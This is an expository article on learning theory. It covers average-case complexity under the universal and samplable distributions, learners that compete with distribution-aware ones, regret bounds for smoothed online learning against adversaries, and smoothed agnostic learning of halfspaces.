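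A form of the principle also holds for error probabilities. Averaging over inputs therefore gains nothing beyond what a program's own randomness provides unless some distributions are ruled out. Ruling them out is reasonable for ordinary customer questions, since nothing pushes those towards the hardest distribution, but an attacker who chooses the questions may come close to it.

### The universal distribution

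Yao's hardest distribution depends on the problem, but Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, showed that there is a single distribution under which every program's average-case complexity is of the same order as its worst-case complexity.

Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. The universal distribution gives x the weight u(x) = 2^(−K(x)), so inputs with short programs get high weight. A list of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical random list has none much shorter than the list itself.

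The universal distribution u dominates every distribution P that a program can compute or at least approximate from below. For each such P, there is a constant c such that P(x) ≤ c·u(x) for every x. This constant is about 2 to the power of the length of the shortest program for P.

Li and Vitanyi's theorem covers every program that halts on all inputs. If inputs of a given length come from the universal distribution, the program's average cost is of the same order as its worst-case cost. The proof is short:

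1. For each input length, run the program on every input and pick the first one, in alphabetical order, that attains the maximum cost T.
2. Define P to give this input all the weight that u gives to inputs of that length, and to give the other inputs nothing. A program can approximate P from below, because it can find the worst input by trial and can approximate u from below.
3. Since c·u dominates P, the worst input has at least a fraction 1/c of the universal weight for its length.
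4. The average cost is therefore at least T/c. It cannot exceed T, and c does not depend on the length.

The argument works because "the first input of length 1,000 on which this program is slowest" is a short description of that input, however irregular it looks.

Li and Vitanyi illustrate the theorem with the sorting algorithm Quicksort. A simple version that divides the list at its first item makes about 11,000 comparisons on 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 on a sorted list. If all orders are equally likely, the sorted list has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁶⁸ and barely affects the average. But programs often receive sorted or nearly sorted lists. If 5% of lists were sorted and the rest were in random order, the average would be about 35,000. Li and Vitanyi argue that real inputs are closer to the universal distribution than to the uniform one, so worst-case running time matters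 in practice.

They are right about the uniform distribution, but the constant c limits what the theorem implies about real data. If the shortest program for P is 100 bits long, c is about 10³⁰, and the proof guarantees only that the average time is at least T/10³⁰. This bound is still informative for a program whose worst-case time doubles with every extra bit of input, since 100 more bits make up for the constant. For a program with quadratic worst-case time, the bound is less than one step on any list of under 10¹⁵ items.

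In smoothed analysis, a distribution P with P(x) ≤ c·u(x) is called σ-smooth, with base measure u and σ = 1/c. By the density-ratio inequality, the failure rate under any computable distribution P is therefore at most c times the rate under u. A description of what customers ask would surely take more than 100 bits, which makes c too large for this bound to be useful. It is also impossible to calculate u exactly, because no program can compute K(x) for every x.

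### Distributions that an efficient process can generate

The first worst input has a short description but takes a very long time to find. For 100-bit inputs, the program in the proof has to try all 2¹⁰⁰. This suggests excluding distributions that no efficient process can generate. A distribution is samplable if an efficient algorithm, given random bits, outputs each input with the right probability. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that the universal distribution may not be samplable and cites Li and Vitanyi's theorem as the reason to restrict the class of distributions.

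Restricting the unknown distribution to samplable ones affects which inputs can be hard. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) characterises the yes/no problems that are easy on average under every samplable distribution. It compares the length of the shortest program that prints an input quickly with the length of the shortest program that prints it at all. Under a strong unproven assumption about computational hardness, a problem is easy on average in this sense exactly when an algorithm can solve it on every input in time exponential in the difference between the two lengths, up to a polynomial factor. The difference is small for a sorted list, which has a short, fast program, and for a random list, which has no short program, so the algorithm must be fast on both. It may be slow only on inputs that have a short description but take a long time to generate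 from it, and the first input on which the algorithm is slowest can be one of these. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) presents a version that needs no unproven assumption and measures description length with the help of random bits.

These results concern running time. For learning, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) prove in *Samplability makes learning easier* that samplability can reduce the number of examples needed from exponential to polynomial. They fix a set H of bit strings. A rule in their class may label the members of H in any way but must label all other strings "no", so the VC dimension equals the size of H. Suppose H contains 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits. A learner that must work for every distribution needs at least on the order of 10¹⁵ examples, because the distribution may spread its weight over all of H, and the label of one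 member gives no information about the others.

A small generator cannot produce such a distribution if H is a suitable random-looking set. Measure the generator's size by the number s of logic gates in its circuit. It can store roughly s/100 members of H and output those, but it can put very little weight on the rest. The proof counts circuits:

1. Fix any distribution and choose H at random. The probability that H captures more than ε of the distribution's weight, not counting its k heaviest points, falls exponentially in εk.
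2. The number of circuits with s gates is limited, to about s raised to a multiple of s.
3. If k is of order (s log s)/ε, the probability in step 1 is small enough that some H evades all these circuits at once.

The learner memorises the labels it has seen and answers no to every new string. It reaches an error of order ε with about (s log s)/ε² examples, where s is the number of gates in the generator. For s = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 10 million examples, ignoring constants.

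The class is highly artificial. The proof shows that H exists without constructing it, most of the rules are too complicated for any circuit of practical size, and the learner never generalises beyond its examples. For rules that small circuits can compute, Blanc and colleagues prove a similar advantage in computing time, but only under two assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is their own conjecture that a suitable H exists whose members are easy to recognise. Proving this conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, a major open problem. They prove the conjecture only in an idealised setting where all programs can consult the same random table.

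Another of their theorems shows that for every s there is a class that is easy to learn when the generator has at most s gates, but that can require exponentially many examples when the generator is larger by a factor of about the string length times log s. For 100-bit strings and 10,000 gates, that factor is about 1,000. A guarantee that relies on samplability therefore needs a bound on the size of the process that generates the data, and nobody has such a bound for photographs or customer questions.

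Samplability is very plausible. If computers can efficiently simulate every physical process, every distribution that occurs in practice is samplable. Blanc and colleagues treat it only as a minimum requirement for real data. But the assumption rules out too few distributions to make learning easy in general. Uniform random strings are easy to generate, so the cipher from the first example is just as hard to learn under this assumption. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that, under cryptographic conjectures, learning is intractable when the problem allows all rules with small circuits, or all samplable distributions. More restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

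### Competing with a learner that knows the distribution

One can ask less of the learner instead of restricting the distribution. In 2011 Malte Darnstädt and Hans Ulrich Simon proposed comparing it with a learner that is given the distribution of unlabelled inputs in advance. An uninformed learner would be "smart" if it did nearly as well as the informed one under every distribution. Darnstädt, Simon and Balázs Szörényi later showed that this is not always possible. For some class of rules, the informed learner's error quickly approaches zero, while every uninformed learner, at any sample size, does hardly better than guessing under at least one of the distributions.

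Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, attribute this failure to an unfair comparison, because the informed learner may rely on a fact that its data could never confirm. Suppose all but at most 1,000 of a million points have the same label. A learner that knows the inputs are uniform can look at one label and predict it everywhere, with an expected error of at most about 0.2%. If half the probability were on the exceptions, the same learner would be wrong half the time. Ruling out such distributions from unlabelled inputs takes a uniformity test, which needs on the order of √1,000,000 = 1,000 inputs. With fewer inputs, the learner may well have an error of 0.2%, but it can't confirm this from its data.

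Dughmi and Pour give the informed learner credit only for errors that it can certify. A certifier takes the unlabelled inputs and outputs an upper estimate of the learner's error. Its expected output must be at least the true expected error for every distribution. An uninformed learner is relatively smart if, given enough extra examples, it comes close to the best certifiable error under every distribution.

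They prove that an existing method, the one-inclusion graph learner, achieves this. For each set of inputs, it minimises the worst possible leave-one-out error, the error made when predicting each label from all the others. If an informed learner can certify an error of E with m examples, the uninformed one needs about e·m²/η examples to reach an error of at most

e·E + η

where e is about 2.72 and η is any positive allowance. If the informed learner certifies 1% with 1,000 examples and η is 0.01, the uninformed learner needs about 270 million examples and has an error of at most 3.7%.

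The square comes from the same birthday argument as the uniformity test. Draw a pool of M inputs from the true distribution, with M a large multiple of m². A sample of m inputs from the pool will rarely contain the same pool member twice, so a certifier cannot distinguish it from a fresh sample. Any error it certifies for the true distribution must therefore be nearly valid for the pool too. With about M examples, the uninformed learner receives a large part of such a pool and can compete on it. Dughmi and Pour also prove that no smaller power of m is enough for every class.

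The result requires no assumption about the input distribution beyond i.i.d. sampling. A relatively smart learner exists when all distributions are allowed, but for some restricted families none does. In a smaller family, certifiers have fewer alternatives to rule out, so the informed learner can certify lower errors and is harder to match.

The assumption about labels is much less realistic, since a single rule in the class must produce all of them without error. People who label photographs or judge chatbot answers often disagree, so natural data rarely satisfy it. The theorem also concerns only the number of examples, not computing time, and Dughmi and Pour leave open whether ERM or any other simple and typically tractable learner has the same property.

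## Sequential prediction against a smoothed adversary

Relatively smart learners need i.i.d. examples, which many learned systems never receive. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, give the example of recommendation systems, which influence what users do and so shape the data they collect next. Online learning drops the i.i.d. assumption. The learner makes predictions one at a time, and the source of the inputs may change at every step and react to earlier predictions. Smoothed online learning restricts the source only through the cap on how much probability an adversary can concentrate.

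### The game

The game lasts T rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The adversary looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses a distribution for the next input. This distribution must be σ-smooth with respect to a base measure μ that stays the same throughout the game.
2. Chance draws the input from that distribution.
3. The learner sees the input and predicts yes or no.
4. The adversary reveals the correct label. It can choose labels as it likes, but if the learner makes random choices, the adversary has to fix the label without seeing those of the current round.

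Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number made by the best fixed rule in its class, chosen in hindsight. If the learner makes 110,000 mistakes in a million rounds and the best rule makes 100,000, the regret is 10,000, or 1% of the rounds. The learner succeeds if this percentage goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A learner with low regret may still make many mistakes, because the best rule may also make many.

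### The halving attack on thresholds

Without a cap, the adversary can defeat every learner even on a simple class, such as the rules that answer yes at or above some threshold between 0 and 1, which has VC dimension 1. The adversary first presents 0.5. If the learner answers yes, the adversary declares that the correct label is no, which places the threshold above 0.5, and presents 0.75 next. If the learner answers no, the adversary declares yes and presents 0.25. Each round halves the interval that can still contain the threshold. After 20 rounds the interval is about a millionth wide, the learner has made 20 mistakes, and every threshold inside the interval fits all 20 labels. The adversary can also choose each label by coin toss and still keep the labels consistent with some threshold, so every learner, including one that predicts at random, makes mistakes in at least half the rounds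 on average, while the best rule makes none.

This attack requires the adversary to place inputs exactly. Suppose μ is uniform and σ = 0.01, so the adversary must spread each input over a set of total width at least 0.01. Once the interval of doubt is much narrower than 0.01, most inputs land outside it, where earlier labels already determine the answer.

If the labels fit some threshold and the learner always puts its own threshold in the middle of the interval of doubt, each mistake at least halves the interval. After 27 mistakes, its width is at most 2⁻²⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻⁹. The chance that an input lands in it is then at most 100 times that width, so the expected number of further mistakes in a million rounds is less than one. The learner therefore makes at most 28 mistakes on average, compared with 500,000 or more without the cap.

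### The coupling argument

The general proof for a known μ shows that the adversary's inputs, however they are chosen, all come from a somewhat larger i.i.d. sample. Haghtalab and colleagues proved this for discrete inputs, and *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (Block, Rakhlin and Shetty, 2024) states it for any inputs. This kind of argument is called a coupling because it generates two random sequences together so that they can be compared.

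In each round, we draw k candidates independently from μ and go through them in order. We accept a candidate z with probability σ·p(z)/μ(z), where p is the density that the adversary chose for this round. This probability is at most 1 because p ≤ μ/σ. The first accepted candidate has exactly the adversary's distribution, so it can serve as the input. Each candidate is accepted with overall probability σ, so all k fail with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ, which is at most e^(−σk). Over T rounds, the probability that at least one input lies outside the pool of candidates is at most T·e^(−σk).

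For σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, 2,100 candidates per round keep the chance that any input falls outside its round's candidates below one in a thousand. Otherwise, all million inputs are among 2.1 billion independent draws from μ. The adversary can choose which draws to use, but it cannot produce a set of inputs that would be impossible in a large i.i.d. sample.

A learner that knows μ can exploit this even when the labels are arbitrary. It first builds a cover, a finite list of rules chosen so that every rule in the class agrees with one on the list except on a set of inputs with small probability under μ. It then runs the Hedge algorithm on the list. Hedge gives each rule a weight, and in each round it follows a rule picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. Whenever a rule makes a mistake, Hedge lowers that rule's weight by a fixed factor. With N rules on the list,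 the expected regret against the best of them is at most √(2T·ln N).

In the threshold example, 100 million evenly spaced thresholds form a suitable cover, and Hedge's regret against them is at most about 6,100. The best threshold in hindsight may lie between two thresholds in the cover, which are only 10⁻⁸ apart. Each gap contains 21 of the 2.1 billion candidates on average, and almost certainly none contains 100 or more. The best threshold therefore disagrees with its neighbour in the cover on fewer than 100 inputs. The total regret is at most about 0.6% of the rounds, with no assumption about the labels.

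For a class of VC dimension d, the cover needs roughly (T/σ)ᵈ rules, so the regret is of order √(d·T·ln(T/σ)). The regret depends on the smoothness σ only through this logarithm, and making the adversary's distributions a thousand times more concentrated adds about 7 to it.

The list is impractically long, with about 10⁸⁸ rules when d = 11, T = 10⁶ and σ = 0.01. Practical algorithms instead rely on ERM calls, each of which runs an optimiser once on a given data set. Block and colleagues report that the known algorithms of this kind have regret of order √(dT)·σ^(−1/4) when they can sample from μ. They also report that an efficient learner that commits to a rule from the class before seeing each input cannot avoid a power of 1/σ in its regret.

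### ERM when μ is unknown

Both the cover and the middle of the interval depend on the base measure μ. In practice the learner is not given μ, so research since 2024 has assumed only that some μ exists.

Block and colleagues studied plain ERM, which does not use μ. They assumed that the labels are well-specified, meaning that some rule f* in the class gives the average label for every input. The labels may be noisy, but an adversary cannot manipulate them. Under this assumption, they bounded the total squared difference between ERM's predictions and f* by about √(dT)/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, credit them with a sharper bound of order √(dT/σ). Chen and Yu also found that the analysis lacks a term for the amount of label noise, and fixed this with a small change to the proof.

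ERM does much better on i.i.d. data, where its total error grows only like d·ln T. Block and colleagues use an example with thresholds to show that a smoothed adversary can make ERM do worse than this. Every correct label is "no". The adversary draws each input uniformly from a window of width σ and moves the window slightly to the right whenever the learner makes a mistake. Many thresholds fit the past data perfectly, and ERM may return the lowest, just above the largest input so far. It then makes a mistake whenever a new input is larger than all the earlier ones. With σ = 0.01 and a million rounds, moving the window by 0.0001 at a time forces at least about 5,000 mistakes.

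The learner that chose the middle of the interval also fitted the past perfectly, so it was a form of ERM too. It made at most 28 mistakes because it broke ties using the fact that μ was uniform.

With arbitrary labels, ERM can fail completely. Suppose there is only one possible input and the two rules are "always yes" and "always no". ERM follows whichever rule has done better so far, and the adversary always reveals the opposite of ERM's prediction. ERM is wrong in every round, while the better rule is wrong in at most half of them. With only one input, σ is already 1, so no smoothness assumption could help.

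### Arbitrary labels

*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gave the first algorithm that handles both arbitrary labels and an unknown μ. A simple version, Cover, divides the game into blocks. At the start of each block, it lists every way the class can label the inputs seen so far and keeps one rule for each labelling. For a class of VC dimension d, T inputs give a list of at most about 2Tᵈ rules. Cover then runs Hedge on this list until the block ends.

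Past inputs replace the unknown μ. This works in any block whose inputs resemble earlier ones, and the cap limits how many blocks can be different. If the adversary moves all its probability to a new region, that region must have a probability of at least σ under μ, so it can do this at most 1/σ times. If the adversary moves only a fraction q of its probability, the new region needs a probability of only qσ under μ, so about 1/(qσ) such moves are possible, each with a smaller effect.

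Cover's regret is of order (d·T²/σ)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. The full algorithm, R-Cover, repeatedly halves the game and runs a version of Hedge at every level, which lowers the regret to √(dT/σ), again up to logarithmic factors. R-Cover does not require μ or σ as input, but it must maintain a separate copy of itself for every labelling, which is impractical for all but the smallest classes.

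When the learner predicts a number instead of yes or no, Blanchard's guarantee compared it only with a rule fixed before the game. Chen and Yu extended the guarantee to the best rule in hindsight for classes with finite pseudo-dimension, a version of VC dimension for numerical predictions. Their algorithm keeps a separate weight for every possible schedule of corrections. For a million rounds, the number of weights has about 6.3 million digits, and they present the algorithm purely as a proof of what is statistically possible.

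### No learner can keep the logarithm

The rate √(dT/σ) is much worse than √(d·T·ln(T/σ)) when σ is small. Blanchard's lower bound shows that no cleverer algorithm can close the gap. For every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which any learner that does not know μ can be forced to make at least

(1/12)·√(d·T·(1 − σ)/σ)

mistakes on average, or T/24 if that is smaller. This holds even when one rule in the class fits every label.

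A slowed-down halving attack on thresholds shows where the square root comes from. Take σ = 0.01 and a million rounds again.

1. Before the game, the adversary tosses 9,950 coins and uses them as the labels in a halving attack. This fixes 9,950 points, each in the middle of the interval that the earlier labels leave open.
2. It lets μ give probability 0.01 to the input 1, whose label is always yes, and spreads the other 0.99 evenly over the 9,950 points.
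3. In each round it presents the next unused point with probability 0.00995, and the input 1 otherwise. Both probabilities respect the cap of 100 times μ.

About 9,950 new points appear over the game. Each new point's label is a fair coin toss that cannot be predicted from earlier rounds, so any learner that does not know μ makes about 5,000 mistakes. A learner that knew μ would know all the points in advance, could work out the coin tosses from their positions, and would make almost no mistakes.

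The attack needs inputs with nearly 10,000 binary digits, so it would not work on ordinary 64-bit numbers. But the same rate appears in less contrived problems. Chen and Yu prove a lower bound of order √(d·T·(1/σ − 1)) for linear predictors under squared loss in any dimension of two or more. When σ = 1 or the dimension is one, the regret for this class grows only logarithmically in T.

The harm from not knowing μ is even clearer when the learner forecasts probabilities. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the label that occurred. When μ is known, a learner can keep the regret to about d for suitable classes, up to factors logarithmic in the length of the game. When μ is unknown, they prove that some of these classes have regret of order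 √(dT(1 − σ)/σ), even if the labels are well-specified, and give an algorithm that nearly achieves it. For d = 11, a million rounds and σ = 0.5, which means no input is more than twice as likely as under μ, the regret is about 11 when μ is known and about 3,300 when it is unknown, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Following a perturbed leader

The lower bound left open whether a practical algorithm could reach this rate with arbitrary labels. Voitovych and colleagues come within a factor of √d of that rate using one ERM call per round. They use a form of "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to the past data and picks the rule that best fits the noisy data.

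Write yes as +1 and no as −1. In round t the learner does the following.

1. For each of the t − 1 past inputs Xₛ with label Yₛ, draw a fresh Gaussian number Gₛ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Replace the label Yₛ by the number Yₛ − Gₛ. Its sign is the new label and its size is the weight of the example.
3. Use one ERM call to find the rule f that maximises the sum of (Yₛ − Gₛ)·f(Xₛ).
4. Predict f(Xₜ) for the new input.

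The noise flips about 16% of the past labels in each round and leaves the inputs unchanged.

The case with a single input shows why this helps. After 10,000 rounds, the sum of the Gaussian numbers has a standard deviation of 100. If yes has occurred once more than no, plain ERM always answers yes, whereas the perturbed learner answers yes with probability 50.4%, so the adversary gains almost nothing by choosing the opposite label. If yes is ahead by 200, the learner still answers yes about 98% of the time.

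For any class of VC dimension d, the expected regret is at most of order

d·ln²(2T/σ)·√(T/σ)

The learner does not need to know μ, σ or the number of rounds. For numerical predictions, it averages the results of t separate ERM calls in round t, which adds up to about 5 × 10¹¹ calls over a million rounds.

A single ERM call can require a lot of computation, since agnostic learning is computationally hard even for simple classes. Voitovych and colleagues count each call as one step because practitioners routinely get approximate solutions from standard optimisers, but their theorem assumes exact solutions.

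Voitovych and colleagues report in the paper that the language model GPT-6 Astra proposed the Gaussian version of the algorithm in September 2026, and that the proof took several more exchanges with the model. They say that they verified all the mathematics independently.

### The surprise lemma

The proof compares the algorithm with an imaginary one that runs a form of Hedge on a cover. The imaginary algorithm can use μ because nobody has to run it. The comparison takes three steps.

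First, the two algorithms make similar predictions on past inputs. Each algorithm's average prediction is the slope of a function of the noise. For the perturbed leader, that function is the best score of any rule on the noisy data. For the imaginary algorithm, it is a smoothed version of the best score on the cover. The two functions differ by at most about d·ln(T/σ), and averaging over Gaussian noise turns this into a bound on the difference between their slopes. In each round, the sum over all past inputs of the squared differences between the two algorithms' average predictions is at most about d²·ln²(2T/σ).

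However, the regret depends on the new input, which is drawn from a distribution the adversary has just chosen. The two algorithms could agree on every past input and still disagree on the new one. The surprise lemma limits how often this can happen.

Block and colleagues proved an early version from a fact about sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. A term is a surprise if it is at least K times the average of the earlier terms. In a sequence of length T that starts with a 1, at most a fraction ε of the terms are surprises if K is at least 2·ln(T)/ε. For a million terms and ε = 0.1, at most 100,000 terms can be more than 276 times the average of the terms before them. Surprises are rare because each one raises the average that the next one must exceed.

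This applies to the densities that the adversary gives a fixed input z from round to round, each divided by the maximum μ(z)/σ, because the cap keeps these ratios between 0 and 1. In all but a fraction ε of the rounds, the density at z is therefore at most K times its past average, so a function that was small on past inputs is also small, on average, on the next one. The adversary can do more damage in the other rounds, but the cap limits the total. A smaller ε means fewer such rounds but a larger K, and the best compromise gives a square root in the bound.

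Voitovych and colleagues sharpen the lemma. Let hₜ be a function with values between −1 and 1 that is fixed before the input Xₜ appears, and that is a weighted mixture of rules from the class and their opposites. Then the expected sum of |hₜ(Xₜ)| over all rounds is at most of order

√((ln(2T)/σ) · S) + √(dT/σ)·ln²(2T/σ)

where S is the expected sum of hₜ(Xₛ)² over all rounds t and all earlier rounds s.

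In the second step of the proof, hₜ is half the difference between the two algorithms' average predictions. The first step bounds S by about T·d²·ln²(2T/σ), so the lemma bounds the total difference on new inputs by about d·√(T/σ), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is the source of the extra factor of √d.

The third step bounds the regret of the imaginary algorithm by √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. Hedge normally has to adjust its weights more slowly in longer games, but this version can use the same rate for any length of game because the Gaussian noise provides the stability that slower adjustment otherwise would. The surprise lemma again extends the result from past inputs to new ones.

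### What it costs not to know μ

Suppose that in each of a million rounds, an adversary chooses ten measurements between 0 and 1, and independent uniform noise of width 0.1 blurs each one before the system receives them. The noise has a density of 10 in each dimension, so 1/σ = 10¹⁰ relative to the uniform distribution on the cube, ignoring noise that falls outside it. The rules are halfspaces, which have VC dimension 11.

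If the learner knows that μ is uniform, its regret per round is about √(d·ln(1/σ)/T), leaving out constants and the logarithm of T. This is √(11 × 23/10⁶), or 0.016, so the learner makes 1.6 percentage points more mistakes than the best halfspace. If the learner does not know μ, the expression becomes √(d/(σT)), or about 330. This bound is useless because regret per round cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.016 would take 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, or 14 years at a million rounds per second.

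The table gives the same calculation for other dimensions, with noise of width 0.1 and a million rounds. The column for ERM calls uses √(d/T)·σ^(−1/4), and the last column uses d/√(σT).

| Dimension | 1/σ | μ known | μ known, ERM calls | μ unknown | μ unknown, perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 13% |
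| 5 | 10⁵ | 0.8% | 4.4% | 77% | over 100% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1.6% | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% |

In ten dimensions, knowing μ helps only a learner with unlimited computing power, and smoothness only slightly improves that learner's regret bound. A halfspace with eleven 64-bit coefficients is one of at most 2⁷⁰⁴ rules, and Hedge on all of them has a regret per round of about √(ln(2⁷⁰⁴)/T), or 2.2%, against any inputs, compared with the smoothed bound of 1.6%. The main practical value of smoothness is therefore to make efficient algorithms possible, though their bounds are good only in low dimensions or when σ is large.

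The unknown-μ figures are also too pessimistic for many sources. They are based on σ measured against the uniform distribution, but the bound for the perturbed leader holds for every μ, so we can use the μ that gives the lowest bound. If all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, that distribution can serve as μ, and σ is 1 in any dimension. The expression d/√(σT) is then 1.1% for the ten-dimensional example, even though the learner knows nothing about the distribution and the labels may be arbitrary.

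The same reasoning applies when the adversary picks one of m fixed distributions in each round, because σ is then at least 1/m relative to their average. With 26 distributions, R-Cover's expression √(d/(σT)) is 1.7% and the perturbed leader's is 5.6%. Any preset list of a million distributions is also smooth relative to its own average, but with σ = 10⁻⁶, and both expressions then exceed 1. The best possible bound is informative only if 1/σ is well below T/d, which is about 90,000 here. For the perturbed leader's bound, 1/σ has to be well below T/d², or about 8,000.

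### Whether real data satisfy the cap

In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) determine how far the cap D(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ can be relaxed. They let the adversary choose from any family of distributions and replace the cap with D(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A)), where ρ is any function that goes to zero as its argument does. A family with this property is "generalised smooth". Sets that are very unlikely under μ must still be unlikely under D, but the cap on D(A) need not be proportional to μ(A).

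Generalised smoothness allows distributions with sharp peaks. Suppose the adversary's density on the unit interval rises like 1/√r at distance r from a point of its choice. The density is unbounded, so it violates the ordinary cap for every σ. But a set of width w has probability at most about √w, so the family is generalised smooth. If some threshold fits the labels, the bound for ERM is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, compared with √T under a fixed cap. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 1% of the rounds and √T is 0.1%.

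Blanchard and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough. If a family is generalised smooth, a learner can achieve low regret on every class of finite VC dimension, even without knowing the family. If the family is not generalised smooth, there are infinitely many separate regions to each of which the adversary can assign a probability of at least some fixed ε. The adversary can order these regions and run the halving attack on them, so there is a class resembling thresholds on which no learner can achieve low regret. A particular class may still be learnable against such a family, since the theorem concerns all classes together.

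The fragmentation number is the number of separate regions that can each receive a probability of ε. It gives a way to think about real data without choosing a base measure. Blanchard and colleagues do not measure it on any data set, but for some kinds of data its value follows from the definition.

For text, σ depends on what counts as one input. If the input in each round is the whole document so far, the input in round t has length t, so μ must give a probability of at least σ to the texts of each length up to T. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so σ is at most 1/T and the bound is useless for any T. If each input is a separate document from a stable source, σ is 1. If each input is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, σ is at least 1/100,000 whatever order the tokens come in, but a rule that sees one token can predict very little. Voitovych and colleagues mention text and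 video among the data for which independence fails. Smoothness allows strong dependence between rounds, but it requires the next input to remain uncertain enough given the past, and a growing text does not.

Photographs are often thought to lie near a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. Such a surface has no volume, so σ is zero relative to the uniform distribution. The known-μ results therefore don't apply to photographs, because nobody can write down a suitable μ on the surface. The unknown-μ results only need a suitable μ to exist, and one may well exist for a fixed surface with a fairly stable mix of photographs. If the surface moves, there may be no such μ. Suppose an adversary chooses a height in a unit square and draws points uniformly from the horizontal line at that height. There are infinitely many such lines, and each can receive all the probability, so the family is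 not generalised smooth. If the points are instead spread evenly over a strip of thickness 0.01, only about 100 non-overlapping strips fit in the square, and the cap holds with σ of about 0.01.

Strategic users are the hardest case. A spammer who controls every character can send a new message with certainty in each round, so σ is again at most 1/T. The cap holds only if something outside the user's control adds randomness, or if the user can send only a limited set of messages. A spammer with 500 fixed templates is smooth with σ at least 1/500. But the operator would have to know that the spammer will not add templates, and the spammer has an incentive to add them once the filter learns the old ones.

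An operator also cannot reliably estimate σ from the record of the game. Each round may have its own distribution, and a single input is not enough to tell how concentrated that distribution was. Regret is easier to check. Once the labels of the past million rounds are known, a single ERM call finds the best rule in hindsight, and subtracting its mistakes from the learner's gives the exact regret. If the optimiser finds only a fairly good rule, the same subtraction gives a lower bound on the regret. An operator can therefore measure past regret without assuming anything about σ, and needs a value for σ only to bound future regret.

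## Learning that competes only with noise-tolerant classifiers

The online learners in the previous section rely on ERM calls, and for many classes nobody knows how to run one quickly. Linear programming finds a halfspace that fits every label in polynomial time if one exists, but if even the best halfspace is wrong on a few per cent of the examples, the learner has to work out which ones to misclassify. Halfspaces can split 10,000 points in 100 dimensions in about 10²⁴² ways, and no known method finds the best split quickly on every data set.

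Someone who chooses both the inputs and the labels can hide a hard computational problem in them, so that only by solving it can a learner tell the labels from random ones. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* notes that, when any input distribution is possible, even predicting slightly better than guessing is computationally hard. Like most hardness results, this one depends on unproven assumptions.

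One response is to assume the inputs are Gaussian. The best known method then takes about d^(1/ε²) steps, where d is the number of input dimensions and ε is the permitted excess error. At ε = 0.01, the exponent is still 10,000. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead leave the input distribution almost unrestricted and lower the standard the learner has to meet.

### The smoothed benchmark

Let f be a rule that answers +1 for yes and −1 for no. Its smoothed error at noise level τ is the probability that f(x + τz) differs from the label y, where (x, y) is a random labelled example and z is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The benchmark opt_τ is the smallest smoothed error of any rule in the class. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it returns a classifier whose error on ordinary, noise-free inputs is at most

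opt_τ + ε

The noise appears only in the benchmark. The training examples are unperturbed, and the learner's own classifier doesn't have to withstand noise. At τ = 0 this is ordinary agnostic learning. As τ grows, the noise overwhelms the input until every rule's answer is unrelated to the label, which makes the benchmark easy to match.

If τ = 0.1 and a classifier on the line outputs yes from 0 upwards, the noise changes its output 46% of the time on an input 0.01 from the threshold, 16% at distance 0.1, and about 0.1% at distance 0.3. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the classifier labels them all correctly, the best error without noise is zero, but opt_τ is 4%. With ε = 0.01, a learner could then be wrong on 5% of inputs and still meet the guarantee. If the only inputs are −0.001 and 0.001, equally likely and with opposite labels, opt_τ is 49.6%, so the guarantee is no better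 than random guessing.

Multiplying those two inputs by 1,000 would reduce opt_τ to almost zero. The noise level is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the data, and the theorems all require some limit on the size of the inputs.

Noise affects rules with a lot of boundary the most. Suppose a rule switches between yes and no every 0.1 units. With τ = 0.1, the noisy version outputs yes with a probability between 49.5% and 50.5% at every input, so its smoothed error is close to 50% whatever the labels are. The learner doesn't have to compete with rules like this, which could otherwise encode hard puzzles.

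### Fitting a polynomial

The algorithm is polynomial regression, which researchers already used for agnostic learning with Gaussian inputs. It has three steps.

1. Among all polynomials p of degree at most D in the d input variables, find the one with the smallest average distance |p(x) − y| on the training examples. This is a linear program.
2. Choose the cut-off t between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest mistakes on the training examples when the classifier answers yes wherever p(x) > t.
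3. Return that classifier.

If an example has label +1, the classifier gets it wrong only when the cut-off t is at least p(x), which is true for at most a |p(x) − 1|/2 fraction of the possible cut-offs. For label −1, the fraction is at most |p(x) + 1|/2. Averaged over all cut-offs, the error is therefore at most half the average distance, and the best cut-off does at least as well as this average.

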